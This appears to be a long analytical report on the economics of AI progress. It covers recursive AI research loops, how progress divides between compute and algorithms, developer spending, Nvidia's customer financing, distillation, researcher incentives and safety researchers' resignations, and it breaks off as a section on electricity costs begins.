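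Cunningham and colleagues measure AI capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which applies a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). That paper combined 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 tests to place models and tests on one scale. A model should score 50% on a test whose difficulty equals its capability. One point on the index is the gap between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

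Across models, about 15% more training compute corresponds to one more point on the index, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that 15% more efficiency does too. They infer that each 15% gain in efficiency requires 15% more research effort to maintain the pace, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The loop can therefore sustain itself if one more point makes research at least 15% more productive.

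Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is too high. A twofold rise would give about 4% per point.

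The comparison of 9% with 15% depends on uncertain estimates. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year when all stages of training are counted. Using that figure in their formula, with the other inputs unchanged, lowers the threshold to about 7%, which is below their estimate of the actual gain. But research effort may have grown faster than they assume because AI systems now do more of the work, and that would raise the threshold. They also expect the gain per point to rise as models improve, so an average over 16 points may understate the most recent gain.

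In another loop, better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips and data. Customers and investors therefore add to AI acceleration even if they have no part in designing models. Cunningham and colleagues leave this loop out of their calibration because they expect it to work more slowly. It may not be very slow, though, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year.

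### Dividing past growth between compute and algorithms

Another approach compares how much each input grew in the past. Effective compute is A × T, so its growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of A and T, and each one's share of that sum is its share of progress. Anson Ho and other researchers estimated in 2024 that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or 4.3 powers of ten. Training compute grew by about seven powers of ten in a decade. By these figures, compute accounts for about 62% of the growth and algorithms for 38%.

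Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small modern language model, swapped individual components for older or simpler ones, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most components made less than a twofold difference. Multiplying the separate gains gave 21.7-fold, but all the improvements together gave only a 7.9-fold gain.

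They then trained two designs at a range of sizes: the LSTM, which reads text one piece at a time and was standard until about 2017, and the Transformer, which replaced it. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extended to the compute of 2023 models, these trends imply that switching to early Transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text, cut it by a further factor of 3.7.

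Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency, and the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling make up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the shares of different innovations add up to 100%. Percentage losses in efficiency would add up to more than that, because models would have lost 99.7% of their efficiency without the Transformer and 73% without Chinchilla scaling.

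This result makes the split between compute and algorithms less meaningful. At the small scale of the experiments, all known algorithmic improvements together produced less than a 100-fold gain, even with generous allowances for those that Gundlach and colleagues did not test. Most of the 3,360-fold gain was therefore available only to developers who could afford a lot of compute. If compute stopped growing, algorithmic progress might slow too. However, Cunningham and colleagues note that researchers may have found methods that work at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing, and might have found others if compute had stopped growing.

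The measured speed of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of ever larger Transformers that all use the same efficient design. Their efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by 63% a year, but they are always twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, so measured against that baseline there is no progress.

The 88% figure is extrapolated from experiments on much smaller models than those in use today. The largest had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while leading models have many thousands of times more. The two innovations would still account for most of the gain if the difference between the designs' growth trends were 25% larger or smaller than measured. But the study covers only the initial training on large amounts of text, and only up to 2023. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues,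 2026) notes that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after this initial training.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) measured progress by how much time models save people at work. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers completed tasks such as revising a financial report, either alone or with one of 13 randomly assigned language models. People finished about 8% faster for each year newer the model was. A tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a time saving of about 6%. Since training compute grew roughly sixfold a year, compute alone would save 4.8% a year, and Merali attributed the rest to algorithms. The abstract attributes 56% of the gain to compute and 44% to algorithms, while the discussion section gives 58% and 42%.

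The evidence for this split is weak. If compute had no effect at all, chance would still produce an estimate this far from zero about 31% of the time. Compute could account for none of the gain or all of it. Newer models tend to use more compute, and the compute estimate does not appear to hold the release date fixed, so it may include some of the effect of better algorithms. The remainder includes better data and users' growing skill with the tools, as well as better algorithms.

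The estimates also depend on which outcome is measured. Expert graders scored the models' unaided work on analytical tasks about half a point higher, on a seven-point scale, for each tenfold increase in compute. But when people used the models, the average grade stayed at about 4.3 whichever model they had, so there was no progress on this measure to attribute to any input.

The table compares the splits. The first four rows are calculations from the growth rates that Gundlach and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues report.

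| Measure of progress | Compute | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute over about a decade, with a 22,000-fold efficiency gain | 62% | 38% |
| The same, with the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain | about two thirds | about one third |
| Yearly growth, if efficiency triples and training compute grows 4.5-fold | 58% | 42% |
| Yearly growth, if efficiency grows tenfold and training compute 4.5-fold | 40% | 60% |
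| Time that professionals save (Merali) | 56% | 44% |

The agreement among the three rows close to 60% is weaker than it seems, because one of them has a very large margin of error and the fourth row shows how much a different estimate of efficiency changes the result. The 88% does not belong in the table because Gundlach and colleagues divided the contribution of algorithms among inventions rather than comparing it with that of compute.

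Part of the "algorithms" column belongs to the suppliers of compute rather than to researchers, because researchers need computers to test their ideas for better algorithms. Developers' budgets give a rough idea of how large that part is.

### Where developers' money goes

The research group Epoch AI has broken down the expenses of three developers. It used press reports of Anthropic's projections in December 2025 and the documents that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai published when they sold shares to the public.

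| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | $4.1 billion (42%) | $142 million (45%) | $183 million (59%) |
| Compute for serving customers | $2.7 billion (28%) | $38 million (12%) | $9 million (3%) |
| Staff | $2.9 billion (30%), including other costs | $48 million (15%) | $72 million (23%) |
| Other | Included above | $86 million (27%) | $48 million (15%) |

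All three spent more on research compute than on staff. The estimate for Anthropic fits its later accounts reasonably well. Sacra's *Anthropic* reports that the company spent $4.4 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2025. To reach the estimated $6.8 billion for the year, it would have needed to spend another $2.4 billion in the last quarter, when its spending was rising fast.

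Most research compute goes to experiments, to generating synthetic training data and to models that are never released. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimated the cost of each released model's final training run by multiplying the chip-hours it needed by a rental price. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Without one video model, the MiniMax figure falls to about 12%.

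Given these percentages, a tax or reporting rule that applied only to final training runs would miss most of the compute behind a new model. The percentages also suggest why a follower can spend less to catch up, since a company that learns from a rival which ideas work can skip many of the experiments. MiniMax's higher percentage fits this explanation, but Z.ai's does not, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

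Newer totals come from Anthropic's filings for its share sale in late 2026. In the third quarter, it spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, out of $17.5 billion in operating expenses. That is 56%, or 64% excluding a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. The compute figure includes serving customers, so it isn't comparable with the research compute in the table. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. According to leaked accounts described in capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI's costs were $34 billion in 2025, and close to half of that went to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier.

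### From a cost share to a causal share

Under certain conditions, an input's share of research spending equals its elasticity, the percentage by which research output rises when that input increases by 1%. If an extra dollar of compute produces more research than an extra dollar of salaries, a developer should move money from salaries to compute until the last dollar spent on each produces the same amount. If compute is then 60% of the budget, a 1% increase in compute costs 0.6% of the budget and raises research output by 0.6%. This assumes that the developer can buy as much of each input as it likes at the going price, and that doubling every input doubles research output.

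If the conditions hold, the budgets can be combined with the growth figures. Compute made up 59% of Anthropic's combined spending on research compute, staff and other costs. If compute directly accounts for 58% of progress, and for 59% of the remaining 42% through experiments, its total is about 83%, which leaves 17% for people. With MiniMax's ratio of research compute to staff spending, the figures would be about 90% and 10%. These numbers are rough because they treat all staff as researchers and assume that developers' budgets reflect how useful each input actually is, not just how useful developers believe it is.

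Even a perfect cost share would apply only to small changes. Suppose a tax left developers with 10% less compute every year than they would otherwise have had. Training compute would be 10% lower, research effort about 6% lower and, in the long run, efficiency about 6% lower too. Effective compute would then be about 15% lower. But at the growth rates in the table's third row, effective compute rises 13.5-fold a year, so developers would reach any given level only about three weeks late.

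The delay would be longer if better algorithms depend on scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, or if weaker models slowed research. A tax that reduced the growth of compute would also have a much larger effect than one that reduced compute once. If training compute tripled each year instead of growing 4.5-fold, effective compute would grow about 16% more slowly, before counting the effect on experiments. Progress would stop if developers lost all their compute, which can't be inferred from compute's 60% share of costs.

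Between these extremes, the outcome depends on how easily researchers can replace compute. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the best attempt to measure this from developers' past spending was inconclusive. They suggest giving teams random amounts of staff and compute, or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute or both.

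Spending on compute can also be a misleading measure because it depends on price as well as quantity. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic rented $5.0 billion of compute at short notice in the third quarter of 2026 and told investors that it "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its long contracts. If, for illustration, the price was double, the same machines would have cost $2.5 billion less under long contracts, and compute would have been 49% of expenses instead of 56%. A high price may mean that a little more compute was very valuable at the time, but it doesn't mean that the machines did more research.

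The opposite problem affects inputs that developers get for free, such as most published research and much of the material they copy from the web. These inputs have a cost share of zero, even though a language model would be useless without text to learn from. A government can therefore learn very little from cost shares about what creators and academic researchers contribute.

### The thin evidence on data

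Developers also buy some of their data, including human-written answers, expert ratings and training environments, which are simulated tasks on which a model practises. Epoch AI's breakdown has no separate line for these purchases. Cunningham and colleagues list the available estimates for each part of their model and describe those of data spending as "minimal". They suggest adding up the sales of suppliers such as Surge AI and Scale AI, but this would miss data that developers produce themselves. The price of a single agreement, such as OpenAI's with Reddit, gives little idea of total spending on data.

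The evidence on what data adds to performance is only slightly better. Gundlach and colleagues did not test datasets themselves. They cite a large comparison in which most older collections of web text were within a factor of three of each other in training efficiency, while the makers of one carefully filtered collection claimed a tenfold gain. If better data tripled efficiency, it would account for about 12% of the total gain up to 2023 on a logarithmic scale. If it accounted for all of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could not explain, its share would be about 19%.

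These rough figures cover only the choice of text for initial training. There is even less public evidence on ratings and training environments, which matter more as developers do more training after the initial stage. In their decompositions, Merali and others count any gain from better data as algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". If Millidge is right, much of the progress credited to researchers is partly due to data workers and creators, but nobody can work out how much from the budgets developers have published.

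### When the researcher is an AI

AI systems now do part of the research that improves them, and Cunningham and colleagues collect several signs of this. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also compared its models' decisions about what to do next in a research project with those of human researchers. Models from 2025 made the better choice about half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run AI programmers had grown 100-fold in six months.

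None of these figures measures the share of research that AI does. More code isn't necessarily more progress, and a tiny share may still be small after growing 100-fold. People's estimates of how much AI multiplies their productivity vary widely, from 1.4 to 2 times in a survey of technical workers by the research organisation METR to about four times at Anthropic. Faster programming speeds up only part of a researcher's job. If programming takes half of the researcher's time and AI makes it four times faster, the whole job gets only 1.6 times faster.

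Cunningham and colleagues suggest another way to measure the loop. They multiply the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers by a number that compares the value of a better AI researcher with the value of more copies. Studies put that number between 0.15 and 0.3, so the loop would reach the threshold of 15% per point only if running AI researchers took up between half and all of the research budget. Developers do not publish this share, and the studies date from 2023, when AI systems could do far less research on their own.

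Anthropic expects the effect to grow soon. It told investors in November 2026 that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI, which Rijo links to extra safety rules. The statement is part of the company's required risk disclosures, so it is a warning rather than a measurement. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that the company's core business plan is to build AI that improves AI.

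AI researchers run on chips, so as AI takes over research tasks, more of the research budget goes to suppliers of chips and power and less to salaries. This does not mean that every human researcher matters less.

Suppose training a model takes two steps of 50 days' computing each. AI then makes the second step ten times faster, cutting the total from 100 days to 55. Doubling the speed of the second step after that would save only 2.5 days, while doubling the speed of the first would save 25. If only people can improve the first step, their marginal contribution is now larger relative to AI's than it was at the start, and a researcher who can improve that step may have more influence on the pace of progress than before. Progress would be about as fast without a researcher whose work a model can do equally well.

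## Company and career records: what chip makers, investors and researchers gain

Company accounts and career records show what suppliers earn from AI progress, which may differ a lot from what they add to it. The records still help to predict behaviour, because a supplier that earns more when AI develops faster has a reason to speed it up, whatever the effect on outsiders.

### Chip makers' profits and orders

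Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to October 25, 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making what it sold, was 74.8%, so customers paid about four times what the products cost to make. If one more chip costs about as much to make as the average chip, a $40,000 chip includes a markup of roughly $30,000. By Buchanan's argument, a tax on that chip would help only if the chip did more than roughly $30,000 of harm.

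The accounts also give some evidence on whether large markups pay for better chips. In the quarter, Nvidia spent $9.2 billion on operating expenses, which include research, sales and administration, and returned $28.1 billion to shareholders. The prospect of such profits may have motivated the research, but Nvidia could have earned far less and still paid for all of it.

Nvidia appears to be trying to sell more, unlike a textbook monopolist, which sells less to keep its price up. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August, finance chief Colette Kress said customers wanted more than the company could supply and she expected the shortage to last at least until early 2028. She forecast revenue growth of about 70% for the fiscal year ending in January 2028. That was $100 billion more revenue than analysts had expected, according to *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*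 (Gerut, 2026). By November the forecast had risen to 75%. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that Nvidia's supply agreements run to the end of the decade.

The Chinese journalist 卜 reports in *AI需求仍在狂飙！英伟达最新披露* that Nvidia's purchase commitments to its suppliers rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in one quarter, mostly because of memory. By November they had reached $390 billion, according to Shilov (2026) in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. These commitments encourage suppliers to build factories, because Nvidia takes on some of the risk that demand will fall. They may also keep scarce parts from Nvidia's rivals, in which case some of Nvidia's added output comes at the expense of theirs.

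TSMC makes Nvidia's chips and has a large influence on their supply. TSMC (2026) reported revenue of $40.2 billion for the second quarter of 2026, up 34% from a year earlier. About 56% of that was net profit, almost exactly the same share as at Nvidia. In the same quarter, TSMC spent $15.7 billion on factories and equipment, or 39% of revenue. It plans to spend $60–64 billion over the whole year, according to S&P Global (2026), while analysts had expected $53.6 billion. New chip factories take years to build, so much of this spending will affect chip supply later in the decade.

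Memory makers have gained from the shortage too, partly at Nvidia's expense. Kress expected memory costs to push Nvidia's gross margin down to 71–72% around the end of 2026. On quarterly sales of $115.8 billion, three points of margin are worth about $3.5 billion. Nvidia planned to recover some of this by raising its prices, which would pass part of the cost to cloud companies and developers. Kress acknowledged that the AI build-out had caused much of the shortage.

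### How Nvidia finances its own customers

Nvidia has invested nearly $50 billion in leading AI developers. Kress explained that these companies were growing faster than their credit allowed. They had plenty of customers but lacked the long record that lenders want before financing a data centre. Nvidia has that record and can back them.

The largest example is PORTS-Pike, a campus that SB Energy plans to build on and around a decommissioned nuclear-fuel plant in Ohio. Nvidia (2026) announced the deal in August. The money moves like this:

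1. Nvidia invests $1.5 billion in SB Energy, which will own and run the campus. OpenAI and the Japanese investment group SoftBank already hold shares in SB Energy.
2. Nvidia guarantees costs of the first 4.25 gigawatts of computing capacity. GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings* puts the limit at $105 billion.
3. Lenders can rely on Nvidia's credit as well as OpenAI's, so SB Energy can borrow more cheaply.
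4. OpenAI leases the campus for 20 years. With limited exceptions, it will contain only Nvidia's computing equipment.
5. The campus fills up with that equipment. Nvidia puts its potential sales at about $40 billion per gigawatt for its latest generation, which implies about $170 billion for the first 4.25 gigawatts.
6. Nvidia can use its profits to support the next campus, and OpenAI can use the computers to build models that attract more customers and investors.

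At a gross margin of 72%, sales of $170 billion would bring Nvidia about $122 billion before other expenses. Suppose OpenAI could not get the campus without the guarantee, and that a default would cost Nvidia the full $105 billion and all of those sales. The guarantee would pay off on average if the chance of default were below 54%. An ordinary lender that charged 7% interest for a year, and recovered nothing after a default, would break even at a default chance of about 6.5%. A supplier can therefore gain from backing projects that a bank would refuse.

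This calculation assumes that the guarantee creates the sales. During a shortage it may not, because Nvidia could sell the same chips to someone else. But the campus is due to open in phases from 2028, when the shortage may be easing. The guarantee may do most to keep demand high once the shortage has eased.

Kress anticipated the complaint that this is "circular financing". She said the risk is limited because other customers could use the equipment, and that the developers who need Nvidia's support would account for only about a quarter of its business in the following year. This is a good answer if one developer fails because a rival has overtaken it, but a weaker one if demand for AI falls in general, since the other customers would then want fewer chips too.

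The guarantee could also protect local electricity customers, who are outside the deal. It covers power and transmission costs as well as construction, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap*. If OpenAI left early, these customers might be less likely to pay for power lines that nobody needed.

Nvidia has smaller arrangements with other companies. It guarantees leases for several AI cloud companies, with a maximum exposure of $3.5 billion, and has signed data-centre leases of about 15 years that it expects to hand over to others, according to Jon Peddie Research. In a newer scheme, Nvidia promises a cloud company a minimum income from part of a data centre and takes a share of any revenue above that level. Kress told investors that Nvidia would "get paid twice", once for the equipment and again for its use.

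### A map of 9,700 organisations

Cen and colleagues built a dataset from more than 13,000 public documents dated from November 2022 to October 2026, using a language model to record which organisations supply, fund or work with each other. They found about 9,700 organisations, and their main analysis keeps the 4,520 that appear at least three times.

The most connected 10% of companies have about 80% of the recorded relationships. To compare parts of the industry, Cen and colleagues square each company's share of the relationships and add up the squares, a standard index of concentration. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of companies with equal shares that would be just as concentrated. By this measure, the 740 companies in chips and computing are as concentrated as about 18 equal ones, the 1,204 in models as 28, and the 559 in data as 38.

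Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising, but their evidence is mixed. The share of the top 10% and an index of inequality between companies have both trended upwards. But the number of equivalent equal-sized companies has also risen, which on its own would mean less concentration. All three measures can rise together when many small companies join a network while its largest companies make more deals.

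The researchers looked for chokepoints by dividing the network into clusters and counting each organisation's links to other clusters. In chips and computing, Nvidia has 165 such links, AMD has 48 and TSMC has 27. ASML is not in the top ten, although every maker of AI chips depends on its machines. The measure is better at finding companies with many publicised partners than companies that nobody can replace. A government looking for a chokepoint would also need to know how long a buyer would take to find another supplier.

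Close ties also last. Microsoft and OpenAI appear together in all 48 months, with documents mentioning investment between them every month, and Anthropic and Google appear together in 44. Some loops pass through several companies. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company that helped found the investment firm MGX. MGX invested in OpenAI, which buys cloud services from Microsoft. Cen and colleagues give this as one of eight examples, and do not estimate what share of AI spending flows through such loops or how much of it would have happened anyway.

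The relationships seem to be recorded fairly accurately. When the researchers checked 50 by hand, they confirmed 45, found one error, and could not verify four because of problems with the sources. Coverage is the bigger weakness, because the searches used English keywords and a San Francisco location, and about 80% of the relationships appear in only one document. Even relationships described in many documents can be unclear. In February 2026, 31 documents described Nvidia's investment in OpenAI, but some reported a plan for up to $100 billion and others a deal of about $20 billion.

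### Compute contracts and the pressure to grow

Developers promise to rent computers years in advance. Nvidia disclosed in autumn 2026 that Anthropic had contracted for 2.6 gigawatts of capacity, for delivery up to 2028. The contracts, with several cloud companies, were worth more than $180 billion in total, as 卜 reports. That is between ten and eleven times Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Nvidia also invests in Anthropic.

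A long contract for compute makes it more expensive for an AI developer to slow down. Suppose delaying a new model by one quarter for extra safety tests would reduce a developer's revenue by $3 billion. If the developer rents computers by the hour, it might save $2 billion by renting fewer during the delay, so the delay would cost it $1 billion. If it has to pay for the computers anyway, the delay would cost the full $3 billion.

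Developers also sign the contracts expecting to grow. A developer that has ordered enough computers for the customers it expects in 2028 can't pay for them with its 2026 revenue. Once it has paid, running another experiment costs almost nothing extra, so it has little reason to leave machines idle. A tax on new rentals would not change that until the old contracts ran out.

A developer in this position could still use spare computers for safety research, serve more customers with an existing model or perhaps sublet the capacity. Long contracts are also cheaper than renting at short notice, so a developer that avoided them might need more revenue to do the same work.

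Anthropic has unusual rules that could make it easier to put safety before growth. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before selling shares to the public, it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can generally choose a majority of the board. One class of shares, held mostly by "strategic business partners", has no votes except where the law requires them, which limits these partners' power to vote for faster growth. However, Anthropic would still have to pay its cloud providers if the directors chosen by the trust decided to delay a model.

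### Who else pays if the loans fail

AI companies and their suppliers increasingly depend on borrowed money. The Bank of England warned about this in November 2026, as Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and thought this made trouble in one area more likely to spread to others.

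Most of the possible losses are not external costs. A pension fund that loses half its investment in a data-centre company's bonds was paid to take that risk. An external cost arises when a bank that has lost money on data centres stops lending to a bakery that has nothing to do with AI, or when taxpayers have to rescue the bank.

Circular deals make this more likely because the same event can harm several companies. If OpenAI could not pay its rent in Ohio, Nvidia might simultaneously lose a customer, owe money under its guarantee and see its investments fall in value. Shilov puts Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion, about eight times its latest quarterly profit. Nvidia could probably survive the loss of one customer, but some smaller cloud companies might not. The Chinese news site Wallstreetcn reported in September 2026 that Nscale, one of Nvidia's cloud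 partners, had $103 billion of contracts and relied on Microsoft and Anthropic for 85% of them.

The Bank of England's warning is evidence of a risk, but it does not show how large the cost would be. Even a crash would not necessarily slow AI for long, because data centres would still exist after their owners went bankrupt, and new owners might rent them out cheaply. Outsiders could then bear the cost of a recession without gaining more time to prepare for powerful AI.

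### What researchers earn and where they go

The best-known researchers also profit from speed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, replied that only a few people in senior roles had received such offers.

Such offers can make sense even if the researcher is only slightly better than the next candidate. At Anthropic's 2025 level of spending on research compute, a researcher who made experiments 5% more productive would have been worth about $205 million. The more computers a developer has, the more it will pay for a small improvement in how it uses them.

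Much of this pay comes as shares, which link a researcher's wealth to the company's growth. If a researcher has a salary of $500,000 and shares worth $10 million, and releasing a model early raises the share price by 5%, the researcher gains the equivalent of a year's salary. A serious accident could make the shares worthless, so ownership also gives the researcher a reason to be careful, but only about harm that would lower the share price. Most of the harm from a very large accident would fall on people outside the company.

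Universities have been losing new AI researchers to these employers. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024* found that 71% of new AI doctorates in the United States and Canada went into industry in 2022, up from 41% in 2011, while 20% took academic jobs. The shift may speed up commercial AI, because graduates get access to far more computing power in industry. It also leaves fewer people to teach the next generation or to study AI without a financial stake in it.

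Researchers move between companies as well. SignalFire, an investment firm that tracks careers, found in its *State of Talent Report 2025* that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as engineers at Anthropic were to leave for OpenAI. About 80% of Anthropic's staff stayed for at least two years, compared with 67% at OpenAI. These figures predate the largest pay offers and don't measure what each person contributed.

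### Publication, hiring and distillation

Some of what an AI developer learns ends up with its rivals, which economists call a knowledge spillover. These spillovers spread useful discoveries, but they may also spread dangerous abilities.

Publication is the most open way for knowledge to spread. Readers of a paper about a better training method pay the developer nothing, but the developer may still gain, because many researchers want to publish and a good reputation helps with hiring.

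When a researcher changes employers, the new company gains knowledge that nobody has written down, such as which experiments failed. Developers in California generally cannot stop staff from joining a competitor, because the state does not enforce most noncompete agreements. The new employer pays the researcher for this knowledge but does not compensate the company where the researcher acquired it. That company may respond by giving its staff more shares that they lose if they leave.

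In distillation, a company sends many questions to a strong model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. It pays the ordinary price for each answer, which may be far below the value of what its model learns. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models to build competitors, but developers can find it hard to distinguish this from ordinary use.

In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. An unnamed American official says in Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. In the same article, two people familiar with the Chinese developers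 call it one factor among several.

Distillation gives customers cheaper models, but it can also weaken developers' incentive to take care. Suppose a new model costs $3 billion to develop and earns $1 billion for each month it stays ahead of its rivals. With a six-month lead, the developer can spend one of those months on extra tests and still make $2 billion. If copying cuts the lead to three and a half months, the extra tests turn a $0.5 billion profit into a $0.5 billion loss.

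The copy may also lack the original's safeguards. A model trained on useful answers about chemistry may learn the chemistry without learning which requests to refuse. The first developer's safety work then protects fewer people than if everyone used the original.

A shorter lead also has an opposing effect, because it makes being first less profitable. In the example, copying reduces the prize for winning from $3 billion to $0.5 billion, so fewer companies might join the race. Which effect is larger depends on whether developers are more likely to skip the tests or the whole project, and revenue figures alone don't show which is more likely.

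### Should safety researchers leave?

Critics argue that many safety researchers, too, have sped up AI progress, both through their discoveries and by founding or joining leading developers.

The most discussed case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it to give the kind people prefer. Researchers interested in safety did much of the early work. In OpenAI's *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang and colleagues, 2022), people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The method made models safer in some ways, but it also made them much easier to sell, and OpenAI used it for ChatGPT later that year.

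Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, defended the work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He argued that developers would soon have found something similar. In his view, avoiding RLHF might have slowed progress at first, but people would then have underestimated what models could do and faced a more sudden change later.

The same question applies to Anthropic's founders, who left OpenAI partly because of concerns about safety and then built one of its strongest competitors. Supporters can point to Anthropic's safety research and unusual governance, while critics can point to the $180 billion of compute contracts. Deciding who is right would require knowing what the founders and their investors would have done without Anthropic.

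The dispute became more urgent in autumn 2026. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81*. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". On October 8, Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report*, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

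OpenAI said in reply to Robinson that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports in *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*. There is some evidence for this. In September the company shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI released a successor in November, so shelving Astra may have affected which model reached the public more than the overall pace.

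Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, though he judged current models to be low-risk. His estimate shows that people who agree the danger is great can still disagree about whether to work for a developer.

The usual argument for staying is that someone less careful would take the job. Suppose a safety researcher adds 10 units to the pace of progress and 6 units to safety, while the likely replacement would add 9 and 2. If the researcher leaves, progress slows by 1 unit and safety falls by 4. If the company can't fill the job, progress slows by 10 and safety falls by 6. Someone who values a slower pace would find leaving much more attractive in the second case.

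Very high pay could mean that replacements are hard to find, or that a tiny difference in skill is worth a lot to a company with billions of dollars of computers. Some offers also reflect the value of hiring someone away from a competitor, which may change which company leads without speeding up the whole industry.

The replacement argument is also weaker for a large group than for one person. A company may quickly replace one safety researcher, but it would struggle to replace two hundred in the same month. Bengio's call is addressed to everyone in that position, so it should not be judged only by what would happen if one of them left. A mass departure would also have a larger downside, since the people left making decisions would on average care less about safety.

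### What career records cannot show

A career record may list an employer, a job title, and start and end dates. It usually omits what the person worked on, why they left and who took over their tasks. Even complete records would not show how the company would have developed if the person had stayed.

Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive in November 2026, for reasons unconnected with its chips, and days later the company raised its growth forecast. The raised forecast is only limited evidence that even a famous founder has a small counterfactual contribution. As Kerravala points out, the latest quarter had ended before Huang left, and Nvidia had already set its product plans up to 2028. Any effect of his departure on later designs would take years to appear.

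Economists have learned more by studying many unexpected departures together. *Superstar Extinction* (2010), by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, found that after 112 leading life scientists died while still active, their co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5–8% and did not recover. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), by Azoulay and other colleagues, found that newcomers to a star's field published more after the star died, and that their work was often influential.

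A researcher's departure can therefore slow a team while making it easier for others to enter the field. AI companies may not follow the same pattern, because their staff share computers and code, and because a researcher who resigns can help a competitor. Testing whether they do would require internal records of who worked on which project and how quickly each project advanced before and after someone left.

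## Measurements of the electricity, water and pollution costs

Nvidia's guarantees and Anthropic's compute contracts pay for machines that draw power day and night. Meters, power auctions and satellites record part of the resulting harm to other people, so this harm is easier to measure than a researcher's effect on the pace of AI. The estimates still depend on how much of a price rise one attributes to these machines and on how much money one thinks a longer life is worth.

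### Three ways to raise a household's electricity bill

Suppose the homes and businesses in a region use 10 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 10 billion kilowatt-hours, of electricity a year. They pay 4 cents per kilowatt-hour for the power and 5 cents for the grid, which costs $500 million a year. A developer plans a data centre that will use another 2.5 TWh a year.

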